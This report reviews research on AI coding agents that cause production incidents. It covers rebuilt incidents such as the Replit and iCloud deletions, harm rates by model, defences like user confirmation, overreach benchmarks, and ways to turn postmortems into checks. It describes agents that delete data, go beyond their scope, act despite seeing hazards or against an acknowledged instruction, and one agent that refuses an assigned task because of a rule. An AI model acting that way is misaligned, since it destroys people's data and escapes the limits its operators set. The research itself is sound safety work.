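Wang and colleagues recreated the iCloud deletion offline and gave the task to two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent destroyed the documents in all three of its attempts. Recreating an incident can also establish its cause when the incident report doesn't, because researchers can remove the suspected cause and run the agent again to see whether the harm stops.

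### 108 rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues made 108 rebuilds from 96 incidents in their catalogue. Each rebuild has an incident version containing the hazard blamed in the original report. All but two also have a control version meant to lack only that hazard.

In the Replit rebuild, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demonstration app during a code freeze. According to a text file in the project, testing and production share one database, and the test setup recreates a table in it. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, so the same command does no harm. At the end, a program checks the database for harm, regardless of what the agent reports.

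Five models ran each version three times. Sixty of the rebuilds involve an attacker, so the table also gives results for the other 48, which are closer to routine operations.

| Model | Harmful sessions, all rebuilds | Harmful sessions, no attacker | Harmful controls, all rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 1% |
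| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 0% |

The low rates in the controls show that nearly all the harm came from the hazards rather than the tasks. But agents should fail less often in ordinary work than in the incident sessions, because every incident session contains a hazard that has already led an agent to fail.

Harm rates depended far more on which incident was rebuilt than on which model the agent used. Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 rebuilds, none did in 51, and they split on the other 39. But the 2% is an average, and the choice of model can still be decisive in a particular case. In the Replit rebuild, the models wiped the records in about half of the sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna never did so in 60 further runs.

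The five models are also of roughly the same generation, so a wider range might show larger differences. Wang and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the rebuilds. It caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the original five models on the same rebuilds.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) also gives the environment a large role. It splits the chance of harm at each attempt into two factors: the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope and the chance that the environment lets it succeed. In 20 of the 22 published incidents examined, the environment let the agent succeed. That proportion is probably inflated, because companies have less reason to publish attempts that their systems blocked.

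### Why the agents went ahead

A language model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, such as a list of zero-byte files. The agent did not name the hazard in its text before the harmful action in any of the 164 sessions. In 15 sessions, it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk.

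To find out what would have stopped the agents, Wang and colleagues reran each model on the 7 to 11 rebuilds it had failed most consistently, changing one element at a time. The notes in the table appeared after each tool result.

| Change | Harmful sessions, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note of the same length as the full warning | 83–98% |
| A note stating the hazard | 58–82% |
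| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |
| The user repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| The environment contains a safe way to finish | 67–100% |
| The task names that safe way | 17–60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the fourth row, causing harm in 1 of 40 sessions when the note stated both the hazard and its consequence, compared with 58% when it stated only the hazard. With only 40 sessions, the true rate with the full note could be as high as about 13%, but that would still be a very large improvement. The other four models improved less.

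For Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeating the rule had much less effect than the full note. This may be because an agent can read a rule and still break it without recognizing that it covers the next command. In the Replit rebuild, the rule is to change nothing, but the harmful command runs the tests, which in most projects changes nothing that matters.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues truncated 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step. The same model then chose the next step again, five times with the session unchanged and five times after each of several edits. In 118 sessions, at least one edit reduced the harm by half or more. The most common causes were that the task itself had called for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53 sessions). Some sessions had both causes.

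In another 42 sessions, the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway, and no edit helped. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash account for 37 of these. Better information would have done little in these sessions, so preventing such harm requires a different model or an outside limit on the agent's actions.

Only 14 of the 208 were slips that the model seldom repeated. Human errors are often slips. The GitLab engineer who emptied the wrong server's directory, for example, would probably not have done so on a second try. The agents' errors were much more likely to recur. When Wang and colleagues reran 15 of the rebuilds 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna, the model caused no harm in five of them, caused harm at least 90% of the time in seven, and fell in between in three.

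### What the defences achieved

About half of the rebuilds also ran with defences taken from the original report or the company's fix. The table adds up the results for all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions, narrower credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) |
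| Confirmation by the user | 0 of 135 |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 |

The rows cover different rebuilds, so comparing them gives only a rough ranking of the defences. The people who chose these defences also knew what had gone wrong. Some defences weakened under harder tests, but user confirmation was not put through them.

The perfect score for confirmation may not hold with real users, because the simulated user approved only actions the task had asked for. A real user can be persuaded, as Grigorev was before the DataTalks.Club deletion.

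Confirmation can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 40% of its tasks without a defence but only 7 of 27 (26%) with confirmation. Wang and colleagues think it either waited at the confirmation or had a necessary step refused. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without, and Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 51% to 78%. These figures suggest that the loss is avoidable, but they don't show that confirmation helped those four models, because they also mix different rebuilds.

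### Reasons to expect less harm

Codex CLI and Claude Code destroyed the iCloud documents every time, but caused no harm in the nine other rebuilt destructive incidents they were tested on. These included the Replit deletion, where both agents asked for permission because of the freeze, and the DataTalks.Club and Kiro deletions.

Each product ran each rebuild only three times, so an agent with a 30% chance of causing harm in one of them would still get through all three runs without harm about a third of the time. The nine rebuilds together are stronger evidence. Each product completed all 27 sessions without harm, which would happen only about 6% of the time if the average rate of harm were 10%. But the same two models did almost as well in the simple program from Wang and colleagues' main experiment, so the lack of harm is mostly due to the models, or to these particular rebuilds, and not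 to safeguards in the products.

Some of the reported mistakes may also be out of date. Wang and colleagues say they reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the 108 rebuilds, but the five main models reproduced it in only 57 during the original runs. In another 23, the harm recurred without changes to the rebuild, but only with older or weaker models. In another 16, it recurred after the researchers adjusted the rebuild, for example by giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product.

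No model reproduced the last 12. Seven of these are destructive actions or cloud operations, including versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions set in a simulated cloud. Agents may have improved, or the rebuilds may lack whatever led the original agent to delete things. The published accounts leave out most of the earlier conversation, so we can't tell which.

Rebuilding an incident also involves judgment. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from their records alone, its versions matched the originals in only 6 cases on whether the incident recurred. The result for any single incident is therefore shaky, though the overall pattern is more reliable.

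### Overreach and unfinished work

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in invented tasks. Agents received harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also holds the only copy of some production credentials. The study included 76 pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in 17.1% of tasks without that statement and in none with it. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set that also varied the wording and other details, so 17.1% is close to a worst case.

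The program around the model again made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, which ran without its permission checks, but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which pauses to ask whether to continue. Even with these pauses, OpenHands finished slightly more tasks on average.

In an audit of 10,000 runs, *SNARE* (2026) found overreach in 19.5% of harmless tasks. It adapts its scenarios to provoke overreach, so the rate should be lower in ordinary use. Tests like these also leave out much of what operational norms cover. For example, *SABER* (2026), a benchmark that judges an agent by its actions and the state in which it leaves a project, uses sandboxes that don't fully reproduce cloud permissions, long-running services or company policy controls.

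Agents also tend to stop once the immediate problem is gone. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, many of them repairs. They passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of checks on whether the repair would last (through a restart, for instance), and 38.9% of checks on clean-up. All 18 combinations left something behind. The three kinds of check cover different sets of tasks, so the decline may be smaller or larger than these figures suggest.

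Passing the tests is also a weak sign that an experienced person would accept the work. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. Nearly all the patches had passed automated tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. Some patches broke other code or failed to solve the problem, and others ignored the project's standards.

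This experiment shows that tests miss much of what maintainers care about, but it doesn't separate broken norms from ordinary defects. It also used models from 2024 and 2025, which had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would.

Agents can have trouble repairing faulty changes as well as avoiding them. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of running applications while a program introduced faults from a catalogue of 700: 224 code bugs, 203 configuration bugs and 273 disruptions such as network failures and exhausted resources. Some of the code bugs come in plausible edits that pass the service's unit tests, much like faulty changes that pass real checks.

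A run includes about 60 faults in an hour, with about six active at once. This schedule is much harsher than a normal hour of operations, because each fault lasts only 4 to 12 minutes and the agent gets a turn every two minutes. For each fault, the agent earns a third of the marks for linking its alerts to an incident, a third for then finding the cause and a third for repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and repairs were rare. On SREGym, an earlier benchmark that presents incidents one at a time, agents resolved up to 78.5% of problems.

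### More changes and the same share of reverts

Data from one software company seem more encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there after the technology chief told staff to double their output with AI. Ten months later, each developer was submitting about twice as many code changes, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. The share of changes that reverted an earlier one had fallen slightly.

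*The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites a survey of 200 engineering leaders by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. In the survey, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human code at the time of review, but 78% reported more production incidents that they traced to AI-generated code. As paddo notes, the survey doesn't match individual changes with later failures, so it can't prove that AI-generated code caused the incidents.

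Both results could be correct. The total number of code changes at the company in He and colleagues' study grew 3.1-fold. If 1% of changes caused an incident both before and after that growth, 10 incidents from 1,000 changes would become 31 from 3,100. An engineering leader would see about three times as many incidents even though each change was as safe as before.

Reverts are also a poor measure of the failures that matter here. A revert happens only if someone notices the harm, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change rather than repair it with another. In the log-retention example, an engineer might set a new retention period instead, and the lost logs would not appear in the revert rate. A command that an agent ran directly in production would not appear there either. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

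Meanwhile, the share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. They can find many bugs, but like the agents, they have difficulty with unwritten norms.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no sign of AI. So reviewers were giving all code less attention, and AI-assisted code somewhat less than the rest.

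### Rating the six classes

Here, an agent is "prone" to a class of failure if it would cause such failures more often than an experienced operator with the same access. None of these experiments tested human operators on the same tasks, so the ratings are based partly on how the failures arise.

| Class | How prone agents are | Main mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Very | Missing context | Moderate: controlled rebuilds of selected incidents |
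| Hidden dependency | Very | Missing context | Moderate: several indirect tests |
| Ungoverned route | Probably more than people | Shortest path to the goal | Limited: related behaviour, but no test with a real rollout system |
| Delayed effect | Probably more than people | Speed | Limited: short tests and one long case study |
| Interaction | Unclear, but potentially severe | Many copies making one mistake; speed | Weak: mostly theory and small experiments |
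| Unexercised path | No clear difference | None specific to agents | No direct test |

The rating for wrong targets has the most direct support. In the ten rebuilds of wrong-target incidents, each of the five models caused harm in 17% to 21% of sessions. These similar rates suggest that the models share a weakness. An agent learns the purpose of a database or credential from names and files, which can look the same in testing and production. An experienced operator also remembers which server the customers use.

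Hidden dependencies are even harder, because the information may not be anywhere the agent can look. In Jiang and colleagues' search-component experiment, the agent broke two unstated conventions without any sign of doubt. The poor clean-up scores that Gao and colleagues found are consistent with this, since people often tidy up a system as a matter of routine, without being told to.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes another example, from a personal-assistant system that Wu built and ran with the help of a coding agent. A program looked for a file in three possible places, but the deployment process had put it in a fourth, so the program silently ran in a simpler mode for five days. The unit tests passed because their files followed the same wrong layout that the program expected.

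A new employee lacks the same knowledge at first but will probably remember the lesson after one bad experience. An agent that starts each session afresh will repeat the mistake unless someone records the lesson where the agent will find it. The rating therefore compares agents with experienced operators, and agents may be no worse than newcomers.

When routes are ungoverned, an agent may take whichever one reaches the goal fastest. In the rebuilds that contained a safe way to finish, the models still caused harm in 67% to 100% of sessions when the task didn't name that way. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a university laboratory. An agent had acknowledged an instruction not to install a certain tool. Six hours later, after its owner shared an article about the tool and said "continue" in Spanish, the agent began installing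 it.

When the ordinary installation stopped at a prompt, the agent forced it through. It then installed a package for the whole machine and tried an administrator command, which failed. All this took 12 minutes. The agent's instructions to be resourceful before asking were partly to blame. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, and a single case can't show how often this happens.

People also take fast routes, as Cloudflare's engineers did when they turned off their idle testing tool. None of these studies directly tested which route agents choose by giving an agent two working routes, one staged and one immediate, and counting how often it chose each.

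An agent can miss delayed effects because it may finish its work in minutes, and later sessions may have no record of the change. An engineer who changes a service on Monday is usually still around when the disks fill on Thursday. The lower durability scores in Gao and colleagues' benchmark give this some support, although restarting a system tests only one kind of delay.

Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 failures in his system that stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days while the automatic checks reported no problem. People noticed about 70% of them by reading the system's output. Wu deliberately collected silent failures from one system, so his cases show how long such problems can last but not how common they are. Some came from scheduling and deployment faults that could occur without any AI.

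The main concern with interactions is that a company can run hundreds of copies of one agent, which may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 200 agents each have a 1% chance of making a harmful change. If their errors are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one harmful change, but usually only a few agents will make one. If the copies always make the same choice, there is a 1% chance that all 200 make the harmful change together. The expected number of harmful changes is two in both cases, but the second could bring down far more of the system.

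Real copies will fall between these extremes, and repeated runs with GPT-5.6-luna suggest that they can be close to the second. In seven rebuilds, the model made the same mistake at least 90% of the time. Ordinary staged rollouts help less if the changes look unrelated, because 200 agents may each start a separate small rollout.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran several agents in a shared laboratory for two weeks and saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another and loops waste resources. Many of the 20 researchers were trying to make the agents fail, so these failures are possible but may not be typical. In Tian and colleagues' benchmark, agents struggled to repair overlapping faults, which suggests that they might also struggle to recover from each other's changes. The benchmark didn't test this directly, because a single agent ran the system and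 researchers introduced the faults.

There is no good reason yet to think that agents are more prone than people to leave code paths untested. Human engineers at Google, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike wrote code with this flaw. Agents may even do better, since they can quickly write tests for blank fields, oversized files and other unusual inputs. Tian and colleagues chose the faulty edits in their catalogue themselves, so it can't settle the question. Agents produce more code, however, so they may still leave more untested paths in total.

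Agents should also have an advantage where people fail because they are tired or bored. An agent can compare every item on a long deletion list with its instructions, at any hour. It can also give sound advice that a person rejects, as when Claude told Grigorev to keep his two sites apart. When a developer corrects a mistake in a model, every new copy benefits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused no harm in five rebuilds that at least four of the earlier models had failed, including the iCloud deletion.

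One missing experiment is to give experienced operators the same rebuilds, with the same access and time limit, to see whether they also run the Replit tests or delete the iCloud files. Agents' changes also need testing over weeks, in companies that already have reviews, canaries and staged rollouts. The incidents behind the rebuilds mostly happened without such checks in place, so the rebuilds are weak evidence of how often an agent's change would pass all these checks.

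## Stating norms where agents and checks can use them

An agent can't follow a norm it never encounters, and a norm often becomes clear enough to write down only after an outage. For a postmortem to help prevent a repeat, someone has to state the norm, name its scope and owner, choose its form, test it on past changes and set a date for reviewing it.

### From a postmortem to a check

In Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, a permissions change made the file of bot-detection features too long for the proxy, which crashed. The proxy limited the file to 200 features for performance reasons, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Removing the limit would therefore hurt performance, so the simpler norm is to keep the file within it.

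*AgentGuard* (2026) describes a system that learns rules from coding agents' mistakes and writes each rule in five parts. In that format, the norm might read:

- **When:** a program is about to publish a new feature file.
- **Do not:** publish a file with more than 200 features.
- **Unless:** every server already runs a proxy with a higher limit.
- **Instead:** keep the last good file in use and alert the owner.
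- **Apply at:** publication, before any server receives the file.

A size check at publication stops an oversized file regardless of what made it too long or whether a person or an agent made the change. A rule attached to database permissions changes would have helped only if someone had foreseen the connection to the proxy, and whoever changed the permissions had no reason to think about the proxy.

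The scope could be this one file or every generated file that goes to all servers. The wider rule would protect more, but someone must first list those files and their limits. The owner should be the team that runs the proxy, because it will be the first to know when the limit changes. Without an owner, the work can stall. Pope and Sillito cite earlier research in which missing ownership was one reason that repairs planned after incidents didn't happen. In their sample of follow-up tasks at Wikimedia, engineers completed 72.6%. The median closed task had been open for 68 days, compared with 29 for ordinary tasks, and a quarter had been open for more than 447 days.

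In this case, the norm can take the form of a check that blocks publication automatically, because a program can count the features and compare the count with the limit. The check should read the limit from the proxy's settings, since a copied number will be wrong as soon as somebody changes the original.

Engineers should next test the check on past versions of the file. Cloudflare builds a new one every five minutes, which gives 25,920 over 90 days. The check should reject the faulty files from 18 November and accept the ordinary ones. If it rejected one ordinary file in 1,000, it would block a good update about twice a week, and someone would eventually turn it off. Engineers should also make a file with 201 features and confirm that the check rejects it.

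This check would still pass a file that listed each of the usual 60 or so features twice. With about 120 features, the file wouldn't crash the proxy, but it might distort the bot scores. A second check that rejects duplicate names would catch it.

Finally, the owner should review the check whenever the proxy's limit changes, and perhaps once a year in any case. Cloudflare's systems can now fall back on the last good file, so the check may eventually no longer prevent anything.

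### What 22 postmortems produced

Wu made such conversions routine in the personal-assistant system described in the previous section. Every postmortem had to lead to new invariants, which are statements about the system that must always hold. After 22 postmortems in eight weeks, the system had 90 invariants and 827 checks to test them.

Fixing only the immediate bug worked badly. Two days after one script was fixed to load a library before using it, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. Wu began turning such lessons into general rules, and then into scanners, programs that search all the code for violations. No mistake covered by a scanner had recurred by the end of the study, although the study was short.

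Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see how well the checks had worked. The checks in place before each incident would not have fully prevented any of them, though they gave a partial warning of two. Wu rated the checks added afterwards as at least half effective against a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases (87%). In 12 cases, the earlier checks had failed because nobody had thought of that kind of problem, so applying them more diligently would not have helped.

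For months, 67 of the checks ran an empty program and always passed, because their code was in a field that the checking software didn't read. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking a rule and getting no alarm. New checks in that system must now catch a deliberate breach before anyone relies on them. A tool that Wu built to keep the running system in line with its written settings also caused three incidents.

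These results come from one system, run by one person with an AI model as collaborator. The same pair wrote the postmortems and the checks, then judged them without an independent rater. The 87% is their rating of what the checks should do. A count of repeats that the checks actually stopped would be more convincing.

### Four forms for a norm

Many norms are harder to express than a limit on a file's length. The table compares four ways to state a norm so that an agent or a check can use it.

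| Form | What it catches | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced rule in the pipeline | Every breach that a program can recognise | Maintenance, and good changes blocked by mistake | Unforeseen hazards; changes that bypass the pipeline |
| Warning in the tool's output | Actions by an agent that lacks one important fact | Little to build, but frequent warnings may lose their effect | Agents that read the warning and go ahead |
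| Change request with expected effects and limits | Side effects that contradict the request | Work to write and check each request | Effects that nobody thought to list |
| Second reviewer with the system's history | Changes that resemble past trouble, even without an exact rule | Review time and false alarms | Facts that the history leaves out |

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) compared enforced rules with written ones in a personal repository that three AI tools edited every day. In one test, the agent had to add an instruction file, which made the file counts in other documents wrong. Without a check, the agent left the wrong counts in all three runs. When a check rejected its first attempt and listed the wrong lines, the agent corrected them in both runs that it finished. A written rule about realistic time estimates made no difference for an older model,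 which overestimated in two of three runs with or without the rule. These results are only suggestive because each condition had three runs.

Enforced rules go wrong when they match the text of a command instead of its effect. One guard in the same repository blocked a harmless edit because the edit quoted a forbidden command, and missed the real command whenever an extra option separated the words in the guard's pattern. *AIR* (2026) has the agent write enforced rules itself after an incident, then checks the agent's later plans against them before any tool runs. Its example rule blocks every plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders, which would presumably stop legitimate copies too.

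Cloudflare reduces this risk by introducing rules gradually. According to InfoQ (2026), each of its engineering standards has an owner and a status, and begins as guidance before it can block a change. Specialised AI reviewers apply the standards, including those that no simple program could test. Cloudflare reports that these reviewers flagged close to 230,000 violations in 2026 and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, or about 7%. It doesn't report how many of the findings were correct or how many would have led to an outage.

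In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents did much better with a note that stated both the hazard and its consequence than with a repeated rule. For the log-retention change, the tool might warn that finance reads these logs up to 60 days back and that nobody can recover them after deletion. This would work only if someone on the finance team had already registered that use.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a change request in which the agent names, before acting, the resources, the operation and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. The paper's example request prunes old files from a database's backup storage and includes a condition called "active-restores-exist". But the query for this condition only counts storage volumes. A volume remains after every file on it is deleted, so the condition would still hold after the last usable backup was gone.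 Restoring a backup as a test would be slower, but it would check that a usable backup exists.

The agent in the log example wouldn't have listed the finance team's job, since it didn't know the job existed. The request form should therefore add conditions automatically from a register of known norms for each resource. Agents should also have to state expected effects on the form in terms that a program can test. For example, access records would have disproved the claim "Nobody has read logs older than 30 days in the past quarter."

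### Can reviewers with the same gaps correct one another?

He and Yu send the change request to a group of two, four or seven models, depending on the risk. Each model has a role, such as database administrator or backup specialist, and receives the request, the evidence the proposing agent gathered, and a read-only copy of the relevant system state. Riskier changes require more support from models whose errors are less alike, and a specialist in a critical role can veto them. The reviewers cannot make the change themselves.

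The size of the group depends on a score:

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), where R₀ = max(B × P, γI, λD)

B is the share of the system affected, P the level of privilege required, I how irreversible the change is, D the sensitivity of the data, and U the uncertainty of the evidence. Each runs from 0 to 1, and operators set the weights γ, λ and η. Because R₀ takes the largest of the three terms, an irreversible change scores highly even if it affects very little of the system.

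Suppose the log-retention change has invented values of B = 0.1, P = 0.3, D = 0.5 and U = 0.5, with weights of γ = 0.9, λ = 0.8 and η = 0.5. If the system recognises the change as irreversible (I = 1), R₀ is 0.9 and R is about 0.93. But He and Yu's example of I = 0 is a harmless parameter update, and a shorter retention period looks like one. With I = 0, R₀ falls to 0.4 and R to 0.55, so the change might go to fewer reviewers and have to meet a lower standard. To score the change correctly, the scorer must already know that shortening the retention period deletes data.

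He and Yu tested the method on invented scenarios involving databases, permissions and Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many servers. The main results cover 120 unsafe changes and 250 safe ones, with five trials of each.

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model, checking its own request | 18.5% | 8.7% |
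| A group of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A mixed group | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed group approved about two of 600 unsafe requests and took a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on risk. A group of copies of one model did no better than a single model checking its own work, perhaps partly because the copied model was small. When He and Yu replaced the specialist roles with generic ones, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8%.

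The benefit depends on reviewers making different mistakes. When He and Yu simulated perfectly correlated errors, the mixed group approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. Other research suggests that errors by real models overlap a good deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts that into an equivalent number of independent votes:

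9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would have all been wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors. Both studies used language tasks, so the numbers may differ for infrastructure.

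He and Yu's experiment tests whether reviewers notice a hazard when the material they receive contains the facts that make a change unsafe. For instance, the system state shows that a volume holds the only backup from which engineers could restore a database. Missing context is a separate problem. If no reviewer receives any record of the finance team's job, seven reviewers can approve the log-retention change for the same sensible reasons.

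A careful reviewer might still refuse to approve the change until someone found out who reads the logs. To test this kind of caution, He and Yu wrote 40 ambiguous scenarios where the right response to missing evidence is to reject the change or ask for more evidence. These scenarios are the closest to unstated norms, but the main results exclude them.

Reviewers are more likely to correct one another if they work from different records. One could receive the access logs, another the old postmortems, and a third the calendar of month-end jobs and other busy periods. For the log-retention change, one reviewer with the access logs would be more useful than six more models reading the same request. A person who has been on call at month's end would be just as useful.

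### Predicting which changes are risky

A code freeze, in which a company stops nearly all changes for a holiday or major event, is the crudest kind of timing norm. It is easy to state and enforce, but it delays many harmless changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta moved away from blanket freezes. Experts first listed the risky parts of the code, but this took constant effort and blocked even edits to comments in those parts. Meta then trained a model on past changes to score how likely each new change was to cause a severe outage, and blocked only the highest-scoring ones.

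The table shows the share of past outages that each model's scores would have prevented. The regression was the model in use at the time, and the other model is the best of the language models trained for the task.

| Changes blocked | Outages caught by the regression | Outages caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | About 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | About 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | About 89% |

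Most of the blocked changes are still harmless because outages are so rare. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, put the rate at Meta at about two in a thousand. At that rate, about 200 of 100,000 changes would cause an outage. Blocking the riskiest 10,000 would catch just over 80 of these, but it would also block more than 9,900 harmless changes.

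To explain a high score to developers, Liu and colleagues highlight the two blocks of code that the model weighted most. For 53.85% of past outages, the highlighted blocks covered the lines that experts blamed. Across the past outages, developers had to read only about a quarter of the changed lines on average.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. Its data contained 2,980 changes, 149 of which had caused incidents. The best model caught 78.8% of these harmful changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were harmful. At those rates, it would flag about 127 of the 2,980 changes, about nine of them harmless, and miss about 32 harmful ones. A freeze would have stopped all 149 harmful changes but also delayed the 2,831 harmless ones.

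Those figures may not hold in practice. The test mixed older and newer changes, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was judging. Prime Video also had not yet tried the model during a live event. Simply asking a language model to judge changes worked badly. Even when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given examples, about five out of six changes it flagged were harmless, though newer models may do better.

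These models are also poorly suited to catching violations of many unstated norms. The most useful signals in Kurup and colleagues' model concerned the structure and complexity of the code, but the log-retention change only replaces one number with another. Meta's regression is more likely to catch such a change because it also uses whether a file has been involved in earlier outages and whether it belongs to a critical service. But it relies partly on how often the author has worked on the file, and it's unclear what that measures when the author is an agent that starts fresh each session.

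### Why the list can never be complete

The list of norms is never complete, so a company that tries to write them all down will always be behind. Wu's checks missed 12 of 15 incidents because nobody had anticipated the problem. Each time Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for out-of-date documents, a different kind of outdated statement appeared within one to nine days.

Written norms also go out of date. Of 118 agent failures in that repository, 48 were outdated documentation. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi asked a current model to audit the documents, a single pass found about half of the known errors. The rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A manual clean-up removed about a third of that, but then they began growing again.

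The more rules there are, the more often they conflict. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's rules required agents to question non-essential work when a deadline was close. In a test, old deadlines looked imminent, and the agent declined an assigned task in all six runs. Operators' norms can also conflict. One team's disks filled because nobody deleted old versions, while engineers deleted R2's old keys too soon. AgentGuard handles such cases by narrowing each rule's conditions until it is clear which rule applies, but someone has to notice the conflict first.

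Removing rules helps with all three problems. Wu now tries to retire an existing mechanism before adding a new one. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording which model made a rule necessary and retesting the rule after an upgrade. A current model could be tested on four of the old failures, and in three of them the mistake didn't recur, with or without the fix. The 30-run experiment took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. But retesting helps only with rules that correct a model's habits. A rule that records a fact, such as when finance closes the month, should stay until the system or the routine changes, because a model upgrade won't supply that fact.

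An incomplete list of norms can still prevent many failures if it starts with those that recur. Cloudflare's outages in November and December 2025 had different triggers, but in both, a change reached every server within seconds. One rule about how changes are rolled out to servers covers both cases, and it would also cover unforeseen triggers that spread the same way. Cloudflare says the work it has since completed, including safer configuration changes, would have avoided both outages.

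Irreversible actions also deserve early attention, because a company can list most of the ways to destroy data on its own systems, such as deleting a volume, shortening a retention period, overwriting a backup or removing a key. A single rule can require an agent to list what will be lost and who has used it recently before taking any of these actions. That rule would have revealed the finance team's job to someone who had never heard of it, and shown that R2 was still using its old keys. However, a search of the past 90 days would miss an auditor who reads the logs once a year.

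That leaves reversible changes that go wrong in a new way. For example, nobody had seen a reason to write a check for the order of aliases in answers from Cloudflare's address service before the failure. The first time a change goes wrong in such a way, engineers have to notice the harm while the change is still spreading.

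## Canarying and staged rollout, and which agent changes they can cover

Staged rollout is the usual way to notice harm while a change is still spreading. Engineers developed it for software releases, where many similar servers handle similar requests and a faulty version soon produces errors. But an agent may edit a table of customer records or delete a single storage volume, which can leave nothing similar to compare and no errors to count. Whether staged rollout works for such changes depends on how the canary comparison detects faults.

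### How a health check reaches a verdict

Meta's automated system for judging rollouts is called the Service Health Checker. Suppose a new version of a service has reached 1% of its servers. As KL and colleagues describe it, the decision to continue takes four steps:

1. The rollout tool tells the checker which servers have the change, and the two systems pick a matched control group from the rest.
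2. The checker inserts both groups into a metric query. The service's owner wrote the query once, for example as "request error rate", without naming any servers, so the same query works for a 1% canary and for a whole region.
3. The checker applies a threshold to the results and returns a verdict.
4. If the check fails, most of Meta's pipelines restore the old version on the changed servers. Others pause and call an engineer.

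Comparing the canary with the control group works better than setting a fixed limit, such as exceptions in at most 1% of requests, for faults that build up slowly or depend on traffic, because a busy hour raises the load on both groups. The owner also decides what happens when data is missing, which is easy to overlook. Otherwise, a change that stops servers from reporting errors could look healthy.

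Each check also has a rule for which stages it applies to. An owner might skip a check on the smallest canaries, where a few chance errors could cross the threshold, and start it once the change has reached more servers.

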